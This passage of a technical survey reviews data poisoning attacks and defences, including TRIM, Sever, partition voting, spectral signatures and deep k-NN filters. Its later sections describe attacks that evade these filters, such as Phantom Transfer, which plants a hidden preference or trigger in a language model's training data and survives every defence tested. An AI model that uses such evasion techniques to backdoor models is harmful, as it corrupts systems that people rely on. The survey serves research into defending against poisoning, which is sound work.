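| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST-4-9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The data sets with high ratios resisted the attacks, but the two with very low ratios did not. Clean error was a poor predictor of vulnerability. Adult resisted poisoning despite being hard to classify, and removing the borderline emails from Enron made it very easy to classify but no harder to poison. IMDB also fits the pattern, with a Sep/SD of 2.57 and a Sep/Size of only 0.002, though Suya and colleagues relied on Koh and colleagues' results for it because the attacks were too slow to run.

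The evidence is limited to a few data sets, and Adult's fit depends partly on how the researchers calculated the ratios. Including the points that the clean model gets wrong lowers Adult's Sep/SD to 1.45, close to Enron's, although its Sep/Size is still 0.18. The normal model is also only a rough guide to real data. For a data set with Enron's Sep/SD, it predicts a clean error of about 28%, ten times Enron's true error.

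Dogfish also has more features than training images, which can break the 2017 certificate's assumption that test error stays close to the error on clean training images. An attacker who knew the test images could raise the error on them to 32% with 3% poison, while the error on the clean training images rose only to 6.5%.

Stronger evidence comes from altering a single data set. Suya and colleagues let poisoned MNIST-1-7 images have pixel values up to ten times the normal maximum but left the clean images unchanged. This reduced Sep/Size from 0.23 to 0.02 without affecting Sep/SD, and the attack's effect grew from 2.4 points to 15.6. They also replaced some images far from the boundary with copies of images near it. As Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, the attack's effect grew to 8.1 points, but Sep/Size also fell, so this second test does not isolate the effect of separation.

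None of this proves that MNIST-1-7 is safe without a filter. The best attack reached an error of 3.6% with 3% poison, but the approximate upper bound was 20.1%. On Dogfish, the corresponding figures were 8.7% and 34.9%.

### What the L2 and slab filters change

Suya and colleagues repeated some of the attacks with the L2 and slab filters in place. The filters left Sep/SD unchanged but shrank the region where poison points could be placed. On MNIST-1-7 with 10% poison, Sep/Size rose from 0.23 to 0.43 and the increase in error fell from 7.7 percentage points to 1.0. On Dogfish with 3% poison, the filters roughly halved the damage.

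On Enron, the filters raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still increased the error by 25.6 points, to 28.8%. Enron with filters had a higher Sep/Size than Dogfish without them, yet the attack did about three times as much damage on Enron. Limiting the poison apparently cannot make up for class averages that are so close together compared with the spread of the data.

A defender might do better by changing the features. In another experiment, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality. Better features raised both ratios and reduced the damage from poisoning, with a correlation of −0.98 between each ratio and the damage. When the networks had been trained without images of trucks or ships, the correlations were −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. The networks had to be free of poison.

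### Poisoning without a bilevel problem

If a data set is easy to poison, the attacker may not need much optimisation. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, place wrongly labelled points where another class is most densely packed. They build each point as a weighted sum of a few real examples and adjust the weights to maximise

the average of exp(−‖x_p − x‖²/h) over examples x of that class

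where x_p is the poisoned point and h is the average distance between examples. The attack never trains the defender's model. It needs only a separate sample of similar data, and for MNIST 15 weights were enough in place of 784 pixel values.

The researchers compared the attack with two gradient attacks that solve the bilevel problem, using pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It did comparable damage, and sometimes more when the defender used weak regularisation. On MNIST, it took about 11 seconds, compared with two to eight minutes for the gradient attacks. Against logistic regression on CIFAR-10, it took less than ten seconds, while the gradient attack took two to five hours.

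These timings are for small training sets of 300 or 400 images and a poisoning fraction of 25%, so they are weak evidence about attacks with 3% poison. Cinà and colleagues also did not test any filters. Their poison points resemble point B in the earlier ten-point example, which the L2, slab and loss filters flagged. An attacker who has to pass those filters probably needs a more careful method, but the KKT attack shows that it need not be bilevel.

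### Neural networks

For a neural network, the condition behind the thresholds is necessary but may not be sufficient, and good decoys are harder to find. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that these networks seem robust to label flips, the usual source of decoys. Its attack therefore works on the bilevel problem directly, using a second network to generate all the poisoned points at once. With 3% poison, the attack reduced accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for a small image network on MNIST and by 5.5 points for ResNet-18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10.

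Lu, Kamath and Yu suspected that a better attack was possible, because directly overwriting a network's weights did far more damage than existing poisoning attacks. They used the overwritten networks as decoys for Gradient Canceling. With 3% poison, accuracy fell by 9.6 points on MNIST and 13.7 on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.8 and 21.7 for the decoys. The attack needed about as much poison as clean data to match the decoys closely.

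Their formula had predicted this, with thresholds of 0.98 for the MNIST network and 1.29 for ResNet-18, but they used the two-class formula because it matched the results better. The threshold they proved for ten classes is only about a quarter as high. The results also show that an attacker can do serious damage far below the threshold, without reaching the decoy.

Part of the damage came from invalid images. When the researchers limited the poison to the range of the clean data, the loss of accuracy on MNIST fell from 9.6 points to 5.9. Sever, a defence that discards points with unusual gradients, reduced it further to 4.4.

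Separation and room for poison explain less for neural networks than for linear models. Suya and colleagues calculated both ratios from the features inside each network. With similar small networks, the ratios correctly predicted that MNIST would be safer than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 had higher ratios than MNIST with a small network, which should have made it safer, but Gradient Canceling did more damage to it.

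### From data sets to single test points

The Lethal Dose Conjecture of 2022 is about targeted attacks. It holds that a data set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned points roughly proportional to N/n before some test point becomes vulnerable. Here n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs to classify that point correctly. Suya and colleagues argue that applying the conjecture to indiscriminate attacks overstates the danger, because doing so assumes the attacker can choose separate poison for each test point.

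In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can change only labels. They prove that measuring a data set's robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, and develop a way to compute lower and upper bounds instead. Exact robustness is also hard to compute for indiscriminate attacks, but in both cases bounds can still separate data sets that are easy to poison from those that are hard.

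Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, use only information from the clean model to predict which test examples are easiest and hardest to poison. They criticise the usual practice of averaging an attack's success over randomly chosen targets, because the average hides how much vulnerability varies between targets. They recommend judging attacks on the hardest examples and giving extra protection to the most vulnerable ones.

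## 2018 to 2026: defences meant to withstand coordinated points

The attacks of Koh and colleagues pass filters that score each point separately, because poisoned points placed together look normal and fit the corrupted model well. Several later defences are meant to measure or limit the influence of a whole group of points. Some still discard data, while others allow poisoned points to remain in the training set and limit their effect.

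### Keeping the best-fitted points

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a defence called TRIM for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The defender has to know how many points are poisoned. If there are n clean points and εn poisoned ones, TRIM works as follows:

1. Pick n of the training points at random and fit the model to them.
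2. Compute every point's error under that model, and keep the n points with the smallest errors.
3. Refit the model to those points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

A loss filter scores the points once, using a model trained on data that still contains all the poison. TRIM repeatedly retrains the model and rescores the points, so the model can improve as poisoned points drop out.

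In effect, TRIM searches for a set of n points and a model that together have the lowest loss. Without regularisation, the best such pair has a total squared error no higher than that of all the clean points with the clean model, since that pair is one possible choice. The best set includes at least (1 − ε)n clean points, because only εn are poisoned. The average squared error on those clean points is therefore at most 1/(1 − ε) times the clean model's training error, or 1.25 times at ε = 20%. This limit does not cover the remaining clean points, and TRIM may not find the best pair.

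The earlier one-parameter regression shows both outcomes. It has 50 clean points at (1, 1) and 50 at (−1, −1), so fitting the clean data gives θ = 1. The attacker adds copies of the point (5, −1).

| Copies added | θ, no defence | Clean squared error | θ with TRIM | Clean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.06 | 1.12 | −0.10 | 1.20 |

With ten copies, the first model's error is 1.7 on the poisoned points and 0.9 on the clean ones, so TRIM removes all the poison. With 30 copies, the error is only 0.7 on the poisoned points and 1.1 on the clean ones, so TRIM keeps all the poison, discards 30 clean points and produces a worse model than using no defence. Almost every random start leads to this result, even though keeping the 100 clean points and setting θ = 1 would give zero loss.

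Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three data sets, covering doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices, with up to 20% of the training set poisoned. On house prices, the attack multiplied the squared error of ridge regression, a standard regularised method, by 60. With TRIM, the error was within 1% of its unpoisoned value for both main regression methods on all three data sets. Huber regression, an older method that gives large errors less weight, more than tripled the house-price error compared with no defence. RONI, the 2008 test of each example's harm, also did worse than no defence on house prices, because a single point has little effect on its own.

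However, the attackers had optimised their points against a model without TRIM. TRIM was also given the exact number of poisoned points, which a real defender would not know. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, ran TRIM with assumed poisoning rates from 0 to 10% when the true rate was 4%. The error rose if the assumed rate was too low, because poison remained, and if it was too high, because TRIM discarded useful clean data. Their version, iTrim, searches for the best estimate of the rate, and they found it effective on 26 data sets.

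Huber regression, which did badly on house prices, held up well against a different attack on the warfarin records. Müller and colleagues added 2% poisoned data to these records, about as much as each of the 59 contributors had supplied on average. This raised the median error of seven regression methods from 8.49 to 11.07, but Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46.

### Losses with an upper limit

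TRIM limits the influence of badly fitted points by leaving them out. A defender could instead cap the amount that any single point can add to the loss.

The simplest such loss counts errors, with 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Suppose the defender could find the classifier with the fewest errors on the whole training set. The clean model makes E errors on the clean data and at most εn on the poison. The chosen classifier makes no more errors than that in total, so it makes at most E + εn on the clean data. Its error rate there can exceed the clean model's by at most ε, which equals s/(1 − s) if s is the poisoned share of all the data.

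If the defender chose the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, 3% poison could raise the clean training error by no more than three percentage points, whatever the attacker did. By comparison, the attacks on SVMs raised the test error on Enron by about 20 points. But finding that classifier is NP-hard in general, and the limit applies only to training error. Enron has more features than emails, so many classifiers may fit the training set perfectly, and some may do badly on new mail.

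A compromise is to cap the hinge loss, for example at 2. This limits each point's influence but makes the loss non-convex. In the earlier one-parameter classifier, 100 clean points have margin θ and the attacker adds 30 points at x = −4 labelled +1. With the ordinary hinge loss, training ends at θ = −0.25 and every clean prediction is wrong.

With the cut-off, the best model is θ = 1. Its total loss, divided by the number of clean points, is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, compared with 1.25 at θ = −0.25. But a training procedure that starts at θ = 0 and only takes small steps that lower the loss still ends at −0.25. To reach θ = 1, it would first have to let the loss rise to 1.35. As with TRIM, a practical algorithm may not find the best solution, even though that solution is safe.

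### Sever: looking for a shared pull on the model

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look at the gradients of the training points, or their pulls on the model's parameters, instead of their features or losses. Their method, Sever, repeats these steps:

1. Train the model on the current data.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
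3. Use the singular value decomposition to find the direction v along which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each point the score (centred gradient · v)², and remove the points with the highest scores.

Sever and the SVD filter both use singular value decomposition, but the SVD filter keeps the points closest to the leading directions of the features. A large group of copies can therefore pass it by creating a leading direction. Sever gives the highest outlier scores to such a group if its gradients dominate the leading direction.

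This works because, as in the KKT attack, the poisoned points' gradients must cancel those of the clean points when training ends. Leaving regularisation aside, if the clean points have an average gradient of g, the poisoned points have an average of −g/ε, which is larger when there are fewer of them. With 30 copies of (5, −1) in the regression example, each clean point has a gradient of −1.06 and each poisoned point has one of 3.53. Their scores are 1.1 and 12.5, so Sever would remove the poisoned points, which TRIM keeps.

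Real clean gradients vary, which gives the poison somewhere to hide. Along the direction of g, the poison adds about

ε × (‖g‖/ε)² = ‖g‖²/ε

to the variance of the gradients. If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the poison stands out once ‖g‖ is well above σ√ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a corresponding guarantee. With probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a model at which the gradient of the true loss is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus any error left by the training itself. The number of features does not appear in this bound, whereas many older methods do worse as the number of features grows. The square root makes the guarantee weaker for small attacks, since halving the poison lowers the bound by only 29%.

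The Sever paper tests its defence on the Enron emails against the attack of Koh and colleagues, trying many settings of the attack and reporting the worst result for each defence. The error without poison was 3%. At a poisoning fraction of 1%, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, while the worst errors of the alternatives, which included an L2 filter, a loss filter and filters based on gradient length, ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%.

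At 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error stayed below about 7% for 42 of 48 attacks. In the other six, some poisoned emails had zero gradients after the first training run because the model already fitted them. After Sever removed other poisoned emails, the model no longer fitted those that had zero gradients, and their scores rose. These tests used two rounds of removal. With three rounds, the error was at most 7.4% for all six attacks, still more than twice the error without poison.

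The experiments set the number of removals from the true poisoning fraction, which again favours the defender. The Enron attacks were those that hurt Sever most from a set designed to pass other filters, and no new attack was designed against the gradient scores. The theory suggests that an attacker targeting those scores would spread the pull of the poisoned points over directions in which clean gradients already vary a lot, and would do less damage as a result.

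### Regression attacks that limit their own visibility

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave the attacker two goals, to raise the model's error and to avoid detection. The attacker solves

maximise α L_val(θ̂) − (1 − α) R(D_p) over the choice of D_p,

where θ̂ is the result of training on the clean and poisoned data together.

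The problem is still bilevel, where L_val is the loss on clean validation data, R is the risk of detection and α is a weight from 0 to 1. The attacker cares only about damage at α = 1 and mostly about staying hidden at α = 0.1.

To define R, they take the clean regression line and move it up and down by σ, the typical size of a clean point's error. The risk is the product of the poisoned points' losses under the two shifted lines. For a single point at a distance r from the clean line, it is

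R = ¼(r² − σ²)²

This is zero at a distance of σ from the clean line, σ⁴/4 on the line and 16σ⁴ at a distance of 3σ. The attacker therefore prefers points about as far from the line as an ordinary clean point, but can choose which side they are on. If 30% of all points lie one σ above the line and have ordinary features, the fitted line rises by 0.3σ even though no single point is unusual. That would raise the average squared error by only 9%, so an attacker who wants more damage has to use a higher α or more unusual features.

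The two terms can differ greatly in size, and at first the detection term dominated, so a small change in α made the points jump from obvious outliers to ordinary positions. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues fixed this by dividing each term by a reference value. They compute the points in batches and obtain the gradients by working backwards through a limited number of training steps.

The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The tests used linear regression on four data sets (loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use) and small neural networks on two of them. Poisoned points replaced up to 45% of the training set. The defences included TRIM, Sever and Huber regression. Each was scored by the percentage by which it reduced test error compared with training on all the poisoned data.

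At α = 0.1, the error was higher with most defences than with none. Even at α = 1, some defences reduced the error only when the poisoned share was low, for example below 15%, and increased it above that. In a separate artificial example with one feature, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at a poisoned share of about 24%, even though it was given the true number of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think the model has by then moved so far that clean points fit it as badly as poisoned ones, which is also how TRIM fails in the example with 30 copies.

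Some of the harm in the main experiments came from how the defences were set. TRIM and Sever need a removal target in advance, and the researchers set it to 40% of the data in every test. When only 5% is poisoned, this removes a great deal of clean data, and a defence can gain little against an attack that does little damage. The tests therefore show that a badly set defence can be worse than none, but not how TRIM or Sever would do against the same attack with a lower target. They were also run on regression, with much more poison than the 3% used on Enron.

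### Discarding points by the model's uncertainty

For such large attacks, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which needs neither trusted data nor a target for the number of removals. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean μ and a variance. The variance has two parts:

variance = noise in the data + uncertainty about the parameters at x

BayesClean estimates the predicted mean and standard deviation from the poisoned training set. It accepts points within 0.5 standard deviations of the mean, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects those further out. In the experiments, it rejected the flagged points too. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data raises the estimated noise, so the accepted range widens as the attack grows, and the number of rejected points adjusts to the data.

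On linear regression, BayesClean was competitive with the other defences against small attacks. It did better than most of them once the poisoned share exceeded about 20% to 30%, even when the attacker tried to avoid detection. Its benefit also varied less with the amount of poison. Another defence, DUTI, did well on most of the data sets, but it relies on a small set of trusted data. On neural networks, BayesClean was often useful against large stealthy attacks, though every defence sometimes gave worse results than using no defence.

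If the noise follows a normal distribution, only 38% of clean points fall inside the half-deviation band, so a defender would lose most of the data even without an attack. The formula printed in the paper compares absolute values, and would accept some points outside the band that the text describes. The researchers also did not test an attack aimed at BayesClean. The stealthy attack places its points relative to the clean line, but an attacker who knew about BayesClean could try to keep them inside its band.

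### Voting among separately trained models

All of these methods depend on some visible difference between clean and poisoned points. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead limits how many models each training example can affect. The defender divides the training set into k parts using a hash function, which always turns the same example into the same number. The defender then trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new input. Adding or removing an example therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

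Suppose nine models classify an email, with seven votes for spam and two for legitimate. Two poisoned examples can change at most two votes, which leaves spam ahead by five to four. Three could reverse the result. In general, if the winning class has n₁ votes and the next has n₂, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of added and removed examples is at most

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down,

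with one vote subtracted first if a tie would go to the other class.

This certificate holds for any poison and any type of model, including a neural network. Training must be deterministic, so the defender fixes the order of the examples and the random numbers. The 2017 certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues bounded the average loss under assumptions about the data and the model, whereas this one covers each prediction separately. It applies however similar the poisoned points are, and exact copies help the defender because the hash function puts them all in the same part.

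The cost is that each model sees little data. A guarantee against the 124 emails of a 3% attack on Enron needs a lead of about 248 votes, and so at least that many models, each trained on about 17 emails. Levine and Feizi measured how many added or removed examples they could guarantee against for half of the test images:

| Data set | Models | Accuracy, no attack | Changes tolerated | Share of training set |
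|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.01% |

On MNIST, 3,000 models trained on 20 images each were individually right only half the time, but together they reached 93.4% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the individual models were too weak for this to work, and using more of them reduced both accuracy and the guarantee. The guarantee covers an attacker who can choose new poison for every test image. An indiscriminate attacker has to use one set of poison for all test images, so an attack of the same size may do much less damage in practice.

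The guarantee is far stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images without using their labels, and needs only its own share of the labels to learn to classify them. With 1,000 models, this version's predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images tolerated 392 changed training labels, and its accuracy was 89%.

Later variants divide the data differently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a planned pattern that improves the guarantee. Bagging trains each model on a random sample, and its guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on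 a model trained without poison.

### How much poison any defence can tolerate

If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, voting may already be close to the best possible protection for a single prediction. The conjecture, proposed in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), is that no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned points, where N is now the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples needed for a reliable prediction.

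The argument starts with two possible worlds that require different answers but produce different data only with probability δ per example, say 1%. A learner needs roughly 1/δ = 100 clean examples to tell which world it is in. But an attacker who changes about δN of the N training examples, or 1%, can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other. So the more clean examples a learner needs, the smaller the share of poison it can tolerate.

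Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for two simple classification problems and for classes that follow normal distributions with equal spread in every direction. If it holds in general, voting achieves the best possible tolerance up to a constant factor. The defender trains N/n models on about n examples each, and the vote can tolerate up to half that many poisoned examples. If a spam filter needed 200 training emails to classify a message reliably, the Enron data would be enough for about 20 models, and even a unanimous vote would tolerate only about ten poisoned emails, or 0.24%.

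The conjecture also suggests that voting can be improved by finding models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues changed only the data augmentation, the altered copies of images used to train each model. This doubled the guaranteed tolerance on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs without lowering accuracy.

### Dividing the data by date

A vote can tolerate much more poison if the attacker can reach only some of the parts. For example, if every email has a date that the attacker cannot forge, the defender can train one model on each week's mail. This combines voting with the idea behind the time slices of 2008. If 52 weekly models classify a message as spam by 40 votes to 12, the result stands even if an attacker controls all the mail in 13 of those weeks, no matter how many emails the attacker sent.

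The guarantee fails if the attacker sends a few emails every week, since every model could then be corrupt. Older models may recognise new kinds of spam poorly, which reduces the lead in the vote even without an attack. The date has to come from the defender's own records, because a sender can write any date in an email.

### A few examples checked by hand

A small number of verified examples can replace assumptions about what poison looks like. In its standard test on CIFAR-10, the similarity method of *SAGE* had 22 of them, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different image collection turns every image into a list of numbers, and the defender compares each unverified image with the 22:

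poison score = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ × similarity to verified image j)

Here gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. The defender removes any image with a score of at least 0.5. With τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones scores 0.83. The method does not require training on the 22 examples, so it cannot overfit to them.

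In tests against three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed no more than 2% of the training set. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with up to 100% before. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, which was enough to cut the success rate from 30% to 10%. Backdoors were harder to stop. Four that had worked on about 90% or more of images still worked on 13% to 46% after cleaning.

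The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. The defender wrongly removed about 200 clean images when the examples covered all the classes evenly, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when the examples were chosen at random.

Finding two poisoned images may require checking far more than 22 images. In these tests, 1% of the training images were poisoned, so a perfect inspector would have to examine about 200 to find two. In an earlier study that *SAGE* cites, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. At that rate, an inspector would have to examine about 1,400. Some of the missed images might also end up in the clean reference set, and the researchers did not test the effect of this. Another detector, which relies on 100 trusted images, performed worse than random selection when just one of them was poisoned.

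## 2018 to 2026: filters for neural networks and language models

The filters tested on Enron and IMDB compare examples by their raw features or by a linear model's loss. Raw pixels are much less useful for comparing photographs, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. Filters for neural networks therefore usually compare internal features, the numbers that a late layer of the network computes for each example.

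Most attacks from this period plant a backdoor or another hidden behaviour and leave ordinary accuracy unchanged, instead of raising the overall test error as earlier attacks typically did. Researchers therefore measure how often the hidden behaviour appears and how many poisoned points the filter removes. Filters for language models may assess a text's content as well as its position relative to other texts.

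### Many solutions instead of one

Neural network training is not convex, so a filter that scores data using a network's internal features can give different scores from one training run to the next. For example, a network with two weights might multiply the input x by w₁ to get an internal feature, then multiply that feature by w₂ to get its prediction. If the correct answer is always x, the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1) all fit the data perfectly, and the random starting weights determine which solution training reaches. For x = 1, these solutions give internal features of 1, 2 and −1.

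The attacker has a similar problem. The KKT attack makes the slope of the training objective zero at the decoy parameters, which is enough to make training end there when only one solution exists. But in the two-weight network, the slope is zero at (0, 0), where every prediction is 0, and training would almost never end there.

Random variation also affects which training data matters. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, examined how lists of random numbers affect a language model's stated favourite animal. The most influential numbers varied with the random seed and the order of the data, even with the same training recipe.

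### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the best-known counterpart of the SVD filter. The method, known as spectral signatures, works like Sever but uses internal features instead of gradients. The defender first trains a network on all the data, including any poison. For each class, the defender then finds the direction along which the internal features vary most, discards the examples farthest from the class average along that direction, and retrains from scratch.

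Tran and colleagues proved that this works if the poisoned and clean examples of a class are far enough apart. Suppose that a share p of the class is poisoned and that neither group's features have a variance above σ² in any direction. The method then separates nearly all the poison from the clean data if

(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ²/p

For the guarantee to apply, the averages have to be about 8σ apart if an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. If the attacker adds only 250, they have to be about 11σ apart, so the condition is harder to meet for smaller attacks.

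A backdoor trigger can produce such a gap because it predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly, and training strengthens features that predict labels. The gap did not appear in the raw pixels, and the method failed to find the poison there.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet. The attacker added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one class. These made up 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. The table gives some of the results. The success rate is the share of marked test images that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

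| Attacker's class | Poisoned images added | Success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% |

A network trained only on clean data made the same mistakes on 0.1% to 1.2% of these images, so filtering removed nearly all of the effect. The filter also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a more varied "pets" class.

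The defender needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the algorithm discards 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 500, it would discard 7,500 images in total, at least 7,000 of them clean. Ordinary accuracy still stayed at 92% to 93%.

The method did much worse against an attack whose poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. It caught none of the poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested and almost half for the best pair, while random selection would have caught about 17 on average. The poisoned images' features were barely separated from those of the clean images.

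Researchers still use spectral signatures, including on models that process program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies attacks on such models that always succeeded, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Nearest neighbours inside the network

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) presents a counterpart to the k-NN filter, designed against targeted attacks. In these attacks, a poisoned image might look like a frog and carry the label "frog", but its features inside the network lie among those of aeroplanes. Training on several such images leads the network to misclassify one particular aeroplane.

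This filter uses the labels of an image's k nearest neighbours, whereas the older one uses the distance to the k-th neighbour. The defender finds each image's neighbours in the network's internal features and discards the image if its label is not the most common among them. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, the poisoned images cannot form a majority in any neighbourhood.

This makes concentrated attacks harder. Six copies of a point could pass the older filter, but with k = 5,000 and only two classes nearby, a group placed inside the wrong class would need about 2,500 points to win the vote. Peri and colleagues warn that a tight group can still pass if k is too small. They recommend setting k between one and two times the size of the largest class.

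They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against two attacks:

| Attack | Filter | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
| Feature collision | L2 on internal features | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Convex polytope | L2 on internal features | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

These totals combine many small attacks of 50 or five poisoned images each. None of the attacks succeeded after deep k-NN filtering. The filter worked less well when the class under attack had far fewer images than the others, but repeating that class's images before the vote largely solved the problem.

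The defender had an important advantage in these tests because the network that supplied the features had first been trained only on clean data, whereas the network in the spectral signatures experiments had learned from the poison too. The attackers also had not designed their images to pass a neighbour vote, and Peri and colleagues say the filter may be less effective if the poison does not cluster as they observed.

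### Attacks on the assumption of separation

Both filters assume that poisoned data can be separated from clean data in the network's internal representations. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) presented an early adaptive attack against detectors that rely on this assumption. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that the assumption held for a varied set of existing attacks, then designed attacks that violated it. Filters based on the assumption performed poorly against these new attacks.

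Backdoor attacks can also evade filters on tables of numbers and categories, such as those that banks use to assess credit. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested one such attack on five data sets and four types of model. The attack evaded spectral signatures in more than 78% of cases, even under the settings least favourable to the attacker, and also passed popular outlier detectors. The attacker had full access to the training data.

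In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can recognise backdoors without some assumption about the data or the attack. In one example, an attacker pastes hats onto some training images of cats and leaves the labels unchanged. The trained model then tends to classify other animals wearing hats as cats. Each training image is plausible and correctly labelled, and a clean data set might happen to contain the same pattern. Training on an ordinary image collection can create a similar weakness without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a standard classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball".

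They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when the training set contains k other examples with it. The feature's strength is

g(k + 1) − g(k)

Khaddaj and colleagues look for poison by measuring how adding one more example with a given feature affects the model. Poison therefore does not have to look unusual to be detected. To measure this effect for a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical filter approximates this measurement, and it was effective against a range of standard attacks. The filter may remove the wrong examples if some natural feature has a stronger effect than the trigger. They reply that an attacker could then have used that natural feature as a better trigger.

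### Eleven defences for language-model data

Filters for language model training data can include other language models that read each example. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned collections of short, ordinary answers to give the trained model a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The answers did not openly mention the target. The attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, one of which was a control that removed 10% of the data at random.

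The next table shows how often one model, GPT-4.1 mini, named the target when asked for its favourite in a category. Models trained on clean data rarely named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Language model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
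| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did no better than random removal. Isolation forest, which looks for examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest, helped in only some cases. Paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the four targets for this model, though Draganov and colleagues describe its benefit as marginal. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so small differences mean little.

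On the new data, the filters based on word frequencies or a language model flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean data. Poor design alone does not explain this, because similar filters removed every poisoned example in an older backdoor data set, where the trigger was an odd word.

In most of these tests, every example was poisoned. Spectral signatures are meant to find a poisoned minority within a mostly clean class, so their failure here is weak evidence of how well they would detect a small attack. However, a version of the attack with a hidden trigger, in which half the data was clean, also survived both paraphrasing and the language model that had been told about the attack.

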